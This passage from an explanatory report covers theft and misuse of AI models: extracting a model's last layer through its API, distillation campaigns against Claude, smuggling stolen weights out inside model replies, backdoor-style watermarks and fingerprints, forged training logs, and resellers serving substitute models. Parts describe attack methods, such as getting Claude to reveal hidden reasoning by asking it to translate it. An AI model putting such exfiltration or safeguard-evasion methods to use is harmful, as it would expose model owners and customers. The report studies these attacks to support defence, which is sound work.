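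Carlini and colleagues admit that knowing the last layer has no immediate practical use, and they see no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the steps in between are not linear. The width does give some indication of a model's total size, which companies keep secret. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

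### Copying behaviour instead of weights

*Distillation* copies much more of a model, but less precisely. The customer collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. The new model has different weights and perhaps a different design, but responds similarly. Hiding scores doesn't prevent this, because plain text is enough for training. The customer also needs processors and a reasonably capable model to start from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the originals.

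Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model trained to copy them learns more from that reasoning than from the answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a test by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Providers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

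AI companies also routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The disputes of 2026 are about distilling a competitor's model, against its terms of use and through accounts with false identities.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers who manage large pools of accounts. The company says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the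 model's release.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers systematically. In a later letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of similar conduct. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) identifies the recipients as the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Lawfare reports that Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

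The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, are larger again:

| Company | Its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | GLM | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
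| Xiaomi | MiMo | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ so much that ranking the companies by their totals is misleading. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, part of this traffic was real users' questions, which are harder to recognise than questions written for training.

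On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data taken from others.

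Some of the dates in the warning are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. This doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the warning for which models were used to train which.

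China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies make a strong claim by using the word "core". In February, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

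The published numbers count exchanges. As EconoTimes points out, they don't measure what distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A million exchanges might teach a model a new skill or repeat what it could already do. Anthropic's benchmark test doesn't measure this contribution either, because it compared two kinds of distillation rather than a distilled model with an undistilled one. Good evidence would come from training a model twice, with and without the harvested answers, but only the accused companies could run that experiment on their own models.

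Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with these companies, supports US restrictions on selling them advanced chips, and argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. This is a reason to treat its conclusions about why Chinese models improved with more care, but not to doubt its logs of who sent what.

### Stealing the weights themselves

An intruder who reaches the machine that runs a model can take the original and has no need of a copy. The difficulty is the size of the file. Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who can read the weights but has to smuggle them out unnoticed, hidden in the model's normal replies to accounts the intruder controls. The time this takes, in days, is

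$$T=\frac{M}{c\,E\,N\,s}$$

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the factor by which the intruder compresses it, E the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a chance p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 1%, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the file 16 times shortens it to about six days and raises the figure to 94%.

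Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but rarely by more than four times, because the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can accept a compressed model that works poorly and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small Qwen model to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. It lost 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. They conclude that models can be compressed 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the time needed to steal one from months to days.

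The lower end of that range is well supported, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times rather than 16. The upper end is extrapolated from how closely the compressed weights of a larger Llama model resembled the originals, not from a test of what that model could still do after repair.

A buyer who licenses a model and receives the file has no such obstacle and can quickly resell it. Unless the seller has encrypted the file, the only protection is the licence, perhaps with a different hidden mark in each buyer's copy to identify the source of a leak. Brown and colleagues tested such marks as a defence against intruders, along with ways to make weights harder to compress or to piece together. They found the marks the most attractive defence because they are inexpensive and fairly robust. A mark doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner later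 finds the stolen model and can prove ownership, which can itself be disputed.

### What defences cost honest customers

The mildest way for a service to reveal less is to round its scores, but this is often not enough. If the bank in the example rounded to two decimals, the attacker would calculate weights of 2.01 and −1.03 where the true ones are 2 and −1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to attacks on logistic models, and that even with two the attacker did far better than with labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees more, since it gives different end points the same score. Returning only labels would reveal less to the attacker, but a doctor has good reason to want to know whether a scan is 51% or 99% likely to be suspicious.

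Language models present the same trade-off. Removing logit bias would stop the attack on the last layer, but it would also take away a tool that developers use to keep answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers ban tokens instead, which would preserve some of that use. Hiding only the log-probabilities would not stop the attack, because an attacker can still recover a token's score by raising its bias until the model outputs it. This takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of one.

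**Query limits.** A limit can't protect a model that can be copied with 113 queries. Distillation can evade per-account limits by spreading queries over many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba letter average about 26 per account per day over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, which is fewer than any busy programmer makes. The campaign was easier to detect at its peak, when Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each.

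A provider can detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on one prompt. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the amount of reasoning extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. A company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller.

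Anthropic uses classifiers to block attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, for instance by asking Claude to translate it. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, which had let attackers try repeatedly on the same hidden text. Some developers had to rewrite their software as a result. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a company that sends a million requests a day could still lose up to a thousand of them, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Anthropic also gave up income by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, because distillers pay for what they use.

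It is hard to know how well such defences work elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 120 studies and found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the replies sent to suspected distillers, so that the replies are less useful for training a copy. This defence has the most troubling drawback, because an honest customer under suspicion would pay full price for degraded answers and have no way to tell, whereas a blocked customer knows about the block and can complain.

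Terms of use forbid training a competitor on the model's answers, but the provider can enforce them only against people it can identify and sue. Anthropic says some developers bought saved conversations from resellers, so they needed no account that the provider could close. Strict defences at one company may also just send copiers to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

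The clinic is in a better position than Anthropic because it can sell to a few dozen hospitals it knows by name, under a contract that a local court would enforce. It still can't stop a determined customer from training an imitation on its model's answers.

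## Disputes over who made a model

If a customer copied the clinic's classifier and sold the copy, the clinic would have to convince a court or marketplace that the rival product was derived from its model. The adversary here is a thief who denies the copying. But the accuser can also be dishonest and claim a model that another team built independently, so whoever judges the dispute has to guard against both false denials and false claims.

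### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

In mid-2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Within days a Hugging Face user, pzc163, accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, which publish under the name OpenBMB. The user said the two projects had the same code and configuration apart from renamed variables. Llama 3-V also used special tokens that OpenBMB had created for its own model.

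Copied code is weak evidence that a model's weights were copied, because a team can reuse somebody's program to train its own model. OpenBMB found stronger evidence in how Llama 3-V read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from 475 to 221 BC. OpenBMB had trained its own model to read them, using scans that it had labelled itself and never released. On about 1,000 images of characters from the slips, the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time. No other pair of models in the test had any answers in common.

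The zeros matter less than they seem to, since models that never learned these characters would all guess wrong in different ways. It was more puzzling that Llama 3-V could read the characters at all. Llama 3-V got 236 images wrong and OpenBMB's model got 194 wrong, with 182 images on both lists. If the errors were unrelated, only about 46 images would be on both (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000). Some images are hard for any reader, so identical wrong answers are better evidence than shared failures. OpenBMB did not report how many wrong answers were identical, but its figures imply roughly 118, because both models were right on 752 images and agreed on about 870.

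The Llama 3-V team could in principle have obtained the private scans and trained on them, but the evidence together makes a very strong case that Llama 3-V's weights were copied from OpenBMB's. OpenBMB could run Llama 3-V's weights with its own code after renaming the parameters. When it added noise to its own weights, the results on the bamboo test were nearly identical to Llama 3-V's.

The team took down its Hugging Face page. The two Stanford students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to OpenBMB's, according to Peng of the South China Morning Post. Yicai Global quotes one of them as saying that a third member had written the code and did not respond when the two asked him for proof of originality and the training code.

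### Huawei and a correlation of 0.927

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged *upcycling*, which means enlarging a finished model and training it further. Huawei's technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens.

The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares models by the standard deviations of their weights. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights that control how the model relates words to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, which gave four curves per model with one point per layer. They then rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged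 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when one model was known to derive from another, as with a model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

A correlation of 0.927 has to be judged against the scores of unrelated models. It does not mean that 93% of anything matches. Each curve has only as many points as the model has layers, and two curves that rise and fall in the same broad way will correlate even if nobody copied. Later tests of the method gave mixed results. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on a benchmark of models with known origins. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that it gives high scores even to pairs of independently built models, while two rival methods score such pairs near zero. Both findings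 can be true, because a method may rank derived pairs above independent ones and still give both high scores. The verdict then depends on exactly where the threshold is set.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright line in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025). The line shows where some of the code came from, but Huawei could have used Alibaba's code to run its own weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions a former employee's claim that Pangu reused parts of Qwen.

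Huawei's research lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) later complained in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models, but they list its origin as unclear and give no p-value for it in their text. The HonestAGI result is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it is much weaker than the evidence against Llama 3-V.

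### A false alarm in South Korea

On 1 January 2026, the head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was taking part in a government programme for models trained from scratch, so the charge could have led to its removal. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These parameters keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range.

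The similarity measure was *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is misleading here because LayerNorm parameters are typically positive numbers of similar size. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.3) have a cosine similarity of 96%, even though one tends to fall where the other rises. Subtracting each list's average first gives a correlation of −0.5.

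Upstage held a public briefing the next day and showed its training logs and saved versions of the model. Digital Today reported that its chief executive also said the parameters in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model. That argument is weaker, because even a small part could identify a copy if it were distinctive. The vocabulary was more informative. Only about 80,000 (41%) of Solar's 196,000 vocabulary entries also appeared in the other model's vocabulary, while related models usually share more than 70%.

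The accuser apologised after the briefing, according to a second report by Digital Today. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) credits both the apology and technical verification with ending the dispute. Upstage could answer so quickly because it had kept its logs, and a company without logs could not have done the same.

### What can serve as evidence

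A *watermark* is an identifying feature that the maker plants in a model before release, usually by training the model to give chosen answers to a few secret inputs. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract pictures with random labels. If a suspect model gives the same labels, that suggests it was copied from the watermarked one. This kind of watermark is a backdoor used to support a claim of ownership, and cryptographic backdoors can serve the same purpose.

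In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attach a signature checker like the one in the bank's case to an image classifier, so that validly signed inputs get a prearranged answer. The owner can also give each customer a different signature and set of secret inputs, then use them to trace a leaked copy to the customer who leaked it. An auditor needs validly signed inputs to run the test.

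*Robust Membership Encoding* marks a model using a chosen subset of its training records. During training, a second network learns to tell those records from the rest, and the main model learns to make that easy. Someone with the secret key can later identify the chosen records. On a Texas hospital dataset, the researchers marked 10,000 records, a fifth of the total. The resulting model was as accurate as an unmarked one, and 97% of the records that the decoder picked out using the model's weights were marked. On photographs, that figure was 96%, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.25 points. A malicious code provider can use the same technique to learn which patients were in the data; the only difference is who holds the key. A hospital that used it to prove ownership would have to show the judge patient records.

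A *fingerprint* is a trait the model already has, so it works even if the maker made no preparations. Fingerprints in weights can be very clear when a thief has done little to hide the copying. Bin Adil and Aamir compared sampled weights of a Mistral model with those of a copy rounded to about four bits per weight and found a similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

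If the suspect model is available only through an interface, the accuser has to rely on a fingerprint of its behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models produce each possible one-token answer. When set so that its two error rates were equal, the method wrongly matched 7.3% of different models and missed 7.3% of true matches. An accuser who compared a suspect with 100 unrelated models would expect about seven false matches, far too many to support an accusation.

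*Dataset tests* check whether a suspect model learned from particular records. They work like membership inference, but add up small differences in the model's confidence over many records. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) reported more than 99% confidence in the test's result using only 50 training records. The bamboo slips worked as an accidental dataset test because only OpenBMB had the labelled scans.

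*Proof of learning* is a training log, with saved versions of the weights, that someone else can replay. Upstage's records were an informal version of this.

### Ten matches out of twenty

To see how strong a watermark match is, take a classifier with ten classes whose owner planted 20 secret pictures, each with a label drawn at random. An independent model has no reason to favour the drawn label, so it gives that label with probability p = 0.1. The chance that it matches at least k of n labels is

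$$\Pr[X\ge k]=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The probability of getting at least 10 matches out of 20 by chance is about 0.000007, or 1 in 140,000. An accuser who had one suspect in mind and found ten matches would therefore have a strong case. But if the accuser ran the same test on three million independent models, about 21 would be expected to reach that threshold by chance.

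The calculation depends mainly on p, the chance that an independent model gives the expected answer on one of these inputs. If the pictures resembled the owner's chosen labels, an independent model might give the expected answer half the time. With p = 0.5, the chance of at least 10 matches is 59%, so the same result would be worthless as evidence. The formula also assumes that the inputs are separate trials. If all 20 were near copies of one picture with one label, a model that matched one would probably match them all, and with p = 0.1 the chance of at least 10 matches would be close to 10%.

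The clinic's classifier has only two possible answers, so an independent model would match about half of the labels even if they were random. All 20 would have to match for the probability of coincidence to be as low as about one in a million.

For language models, p is hard to know. On obscure facts, models from different companies rarely give the same wrong answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) scored pairs of models by their shared wrong answers. The median score was zero for models from different companies, while models with a common base mostly scored 0.30 or more. But for open-ended questions, Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical replies to many prompts.

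Shared training data also makes models alike. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared two Pythia models of different sizes, which EleutherAI trained on the same text. Neither descends from the other, but their excess similarity (the amount above what unrelated models show) peaked at 0.43 early in training and was 0.34 at the end. The smaller model's similarity to a Qwen model stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The Pythia models' shared vocabulary, training recipe or text order may explain part of their similarity. An accuser who treated the Qwen figure as normal would wrongly conclude that one Pythia model came from the other.

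### A p-value with 20,806 zeros

Weights allow much more extreme calculations. In a language model, every vocabulary entry has a row of n numbers. Two models that start training from different random weights arrange these numbers differently, even if they learn the same language. Zhang and Goldstein find the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. If one model descends from the other, the rotation will be close to a simple reordering of the n numbers, or to no change at all. A score c measures how close it is, with n as the maximum, and the chance of such a score between independent models is roughly at most

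$$p \approx n!\;e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor n! accounts for the method picking the best of all possible reorderings. In one test, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the vocabulary rows of a small Qwen model, for which n was 896, and trained it further with a different vocabulary. The exponential outweighs 896! only when c exceeds about 102, so the value of 94.5 early in this training was not significant. By the end, c had reached 325.9, which gives a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

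No further data could make that number more convincing, but it is the chance of a match only if the models' random starting points were unrelated. When Zhang and Goldstein trained models from the same random seed on different data, the method matched them, and the two researchers count such models as related by definition. A judge should not treat them as stolen, since two teams that use the same public code with its default seed could start from identical weights. The calculation also can't be used to determine who copied whom.

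### Removing the mark or adding another

A thief who wants to keep a stolen model can destroy the evidence of the theft, or plant a mark in the model and claim to own it. A false accuser has to create evidence that someone else's model was stolen when it was not.

| Evidence | Thief removes it | Thief adds a rival claim | Accuser makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Possible if the thief finds it or trains it away | Easy, so the earlier date has to decide | Easy if the accuser chooses the test inputs |
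| Fingerprint in weights | Hard to do with noise, but distillation leaves none | A match has no direction, so dates have to decide | Possible with a poor statistic or a shared random start |
| Dataset test | Possible with some loss of accuracy | The thief can train the copy on more data | Possible if both sides used similar data |
| Proof of learning | The owner's log is out of reach | The thief forges another log | The accuser forges a log that ends at someone else's weights |

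Random noise is a poor way to remove a weight fingerprint. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the typical vocabulary weight to a small Qwen model, its score on a knowledge test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, while the fingerprint kept 99.8% of its strength. A skilled thief would instead rotate the weights without changing the model's answers. The vocabulary check can then fail, and an investigator has to compare the deeper layers as well. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape their method. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that evasion attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust.

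Behaviour is easier to change. NVIDIA documents that its Nemotron Super model comes from Meta's Llama 3.3, but the one-token test placed it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Heavy further training had changed how the model answers.

The watermark in *Robust Membership Encoding* survived ordinary fine-tuning and pruning as long as the changes did not damage the model's own accuracy, and much of it remained after a specially designed pruning method removed 70% of the weights. Ngo and colleagues' signature checker also survives fine-tuning because it is separate from the classifier, but that separation means someone with the model file could look for the checker and cut it out. Their security proofs cover an adversary who can only query the model, although the thief in their own scenario has stolen it.

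A thief can add a second watermark more easily than remove the first. The thief trains the stolen model a little further on another set of secret inputs, and both sides can then produce a convincing test. The original model helps to settle the dispute because it lacks the thief's watermark, while every version the thief has contains the owner's. The owner can also publish a *commitment* before releasing the model. This is a short code, like a checksum, computed from the secret inputs, their labels and a random number. It reveals nothing about the inputs, but once it is public with a reliable date, the owner can't change them undetected. A thief's commitment would have a later date.

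Fingerprints need dates even more, because similarity between two models doesn't show which came from the other. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet work out the family tree of three related models. A model may also have several parents, since hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one such merge to within 0.011 of the published recipe. That is useful if several makers have a claim, but it requires knowing the possible parents.

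### False claims against honest models

A commitment doesn't protect an honest company if the accuser chose the inputs dishonestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. Such inputs often work on other models trained for the same task. The accuser prepares them using their own model, commits to them, and waits for a competitor to release a similar model. The competitor's model then gives the predicted wrong answers even though it wasn't copied.

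In the calculation, the accuser has secretly raised p. The attack succeeded against every scheme of the usual kind that the researchers tested, and it also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image recognition service. They argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that work across models, which nobody has done.

A judge can make the attack harder by testing the secret inputs on several models known to be independent. If these models also match 10 of the 20 labels, the accuser's case fails. But the comparison models have to resemble the suspect model in task and training, and there may be none for a rare medical classifier. The judge could also insist on drawing the labels at random after the accuser submits the pictures and before the accuser trains the model, which prevents the accuser from choosing labels that other models are likely to give.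 But this only works if the owner involves a judge before there is a dispute.

Dataset tests have a similar problem. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2023) that the test could wrongly identify an independent model as stolen when its training data came from the same distribution as the owner's, even with no records in common. Two clinics that scan similar patients on similar machines would have such data. They also found that a thief could evade the test with additional training, though the stolen model lost some accuracy.

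Bin Adil and Aamir designed their own tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed theft. It reports an inconclusive result when the evidence is ambiguous, and it shows each score next to the scores of unrelated models. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false match in 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the false match rate could still be nearly 3%. *Stemma* (2026), another fingerprinting method, comes with a warning against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

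### Can someone fake a training log?

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) made checking the training log a formal procedure. During training, the owner regularly saves the weights, along with the settings and a record of which examples went into each batch. A verifier picks some of the intervals between saved versions, repeats the training for each, and compares the results with the saved weights. Because different processors round differently, the verifier accepts small deviations. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with only the final weights would need as much computation to invent a history as to train the model honestly.

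*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) disproved this by showing that a forger can slightly alter the training examples so that a training step on them produces whatever weights the forger needs. This took significantly less work than producing an honest proof. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), written partly by the procedure's inventors, reported forgeries that took a fraction of the work of the earlier ones and succeeded under different settings of the verifier's test.

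The allowed deviation is one weak point. Suppose the stolen weights lie at a distance of 100 from random starting weights, and the verifier accepts deviations of up to 0.1. The forger can divide the straight line between the two into 1,001 equal segments, each just under 0.1 long, and save the weights at the end of each segment. The forger then records a step size close to zero in the log. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so they end up within the accepted distance of the next saved version. A verifier could reject such tiny steps, but would then need a general rule for what real training looks like. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can give a provably secure rule without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

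Training that anyone can replay bit for bit, as with OPEN-1B, would remove the need to allow for rounding differences, but it is much slower. An improvement that takes less computation is to publish a commitment to every saved version during training. A thief who steals the finished model can't backdate these commitments. Nor can an accuser claim a competitor's future model by committing to it in advance, because nobody knows its final weights yet.

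Upstage showed its training logs one day after the accusation, which left little time to forge them for a model with 100 billion weights. A company that expected to be accused could have forged its logs in advance. Replaying a log also requires the training data, so a clinic would have to give its scans to the verifier or let the verifier work on the clinic's computers.

### What a judge can decide

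Both sides must trust the judge who runs these tests. The judge sees the secret inputs and must not leak them, because a thief who knew them could train the model to answer differently. The judge must also make sure that the accused company submits the model it actually sells, choose fair comparison models, and set the threshold before seeing the result. A marketplace could do this for the models it hosts, since it already has the files and a record of when each seller uploaded them. But it earns money from its sellers, and a small clinic might doubt its neutrality in a dispute with a large one.

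Even a perfect technical test would show only that one model was derived from another. Legal ownership depends on contracts, employment and copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because they are calculated by a training program rather than written by a person. Deriving one model from another can also be lawful. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows others to modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. If HonestAGI was right about Pangu, Huawei may have been free to use Qwen's weights, and its wrongdoing would have been omitting the notices and claiming to have trained the model from scratch. The Korean dispute was about whether Upstage met the rules of a government programme, regardless of who owned GLM-4.5-Air.

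*One Token Is Enough* found a similar case in Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. The model's answers were so close to those of an open Qwen model that the test could not distinguish the two. The paper makes no claim about intent, and benign explanations are possible. A customer who believed Writer had built the model independently might still feel misled, even if Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had no grounds for complaint.

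Conversely, someone can break an agreement without taking any weights. If a contract forbids training on the answers of the clinic's model, a hospital that trained its own network on them would violate the contract. A comparison of the two models' weights would correctly find no match, because the hospital's weights would be unrelated to the clinic's.

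## Paying for training and answers that the customer cannot see

Suppose the clinic stops running models itself. It pays a provider to fine-tune a large language model on its letters to patients, then pays for every letter the model drafts. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers, so the clinic sees only the letters and the bill.

The adversary is now the provider, or a reseller who passes the clinic's requests on to one. Either can answer with a cheaper model than the one the clinic is paying for, charge for more text than the model produced, or keep the letters and sell them. The provider can also skip part of the training. None of this takes much skill, because the adversary already holds the data and controls the machines.

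### What the provider owes the customer

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions, one on the model and one on the bill. For every request x in the agreed range of work,

$$D\big(S(x),\,M^{*}(x)\big)\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(S,x)=\pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big).$$

M* is the model in the contract, and S is the system that actually answers. A language model can answer the same request in many ways, so S(x) and M*(x) give the probability of each possible answer, including any hidden reasoning. D measures the distance between these two sets of probabilities, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. In the billing condition, τ is the number of tokens the service used, π is the published price for that many tokens, and c is the amount charged.

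Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens and the model uses 3,000, so the clinic owes 3 cents. If the provider charges for 4,000, it breaks the billing condition. The provider could instead make the model write 1,000 pointless tokens of hidden reasoning and charge for those too. This meets the billing condition, because the model did use the tokens, but it breaks the condition on the model. Hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the reply, and the customer can't count its tokens.

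In paid fine-tuning, M* is the model that the agreed training would have produced. The clinic has never had that model, so it has nothing to compare the replies with. Reading or selling the clinic's letters breaches confidentiality, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a separate goal. Such a breach changes neither the replies nor the bill.

Only seven of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues surveyed deal with service integrity. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3% of the studies, while 44.2% concern behavioural integrity, meaning whether a model keeps to its rules despite attacks by users or through web pages. The real imbalance may be larger, because the survey included only a sample of the work on behavioural integrity.

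Customers can do little on their own. The survey covers ten cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. Customers can use six weaker defences without it: five ways to remove or disguise sensitive words before sending a request, and one statistical test of the model. The survey also compares seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and finds none that requires providers to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

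### What resellers and gateways have served

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three services and compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A model sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, and two services seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary one.

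This evidence is strong for some endpoints and weak for others. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has no obvious reason to make that swap deliberately, so some of these mismatches may be errors or careless routing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it or establish intent.

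Answers can also be much worse when an identity test detects no swap. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers, yet the identity test matched it to Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The researchers could not determine the cause. A substitute model can also score almost as well as the real one on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, close to the 44.61% of the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who checked only those questions would have noticed nothing. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

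Better-known providers also deviate, though usually less dramatically. Zhou and colleagues report a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers than Meta's published weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers of one open model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Their test could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to rounded weights and different low-level software. Customers are not told about these differences, and might or might not accept them if they were.

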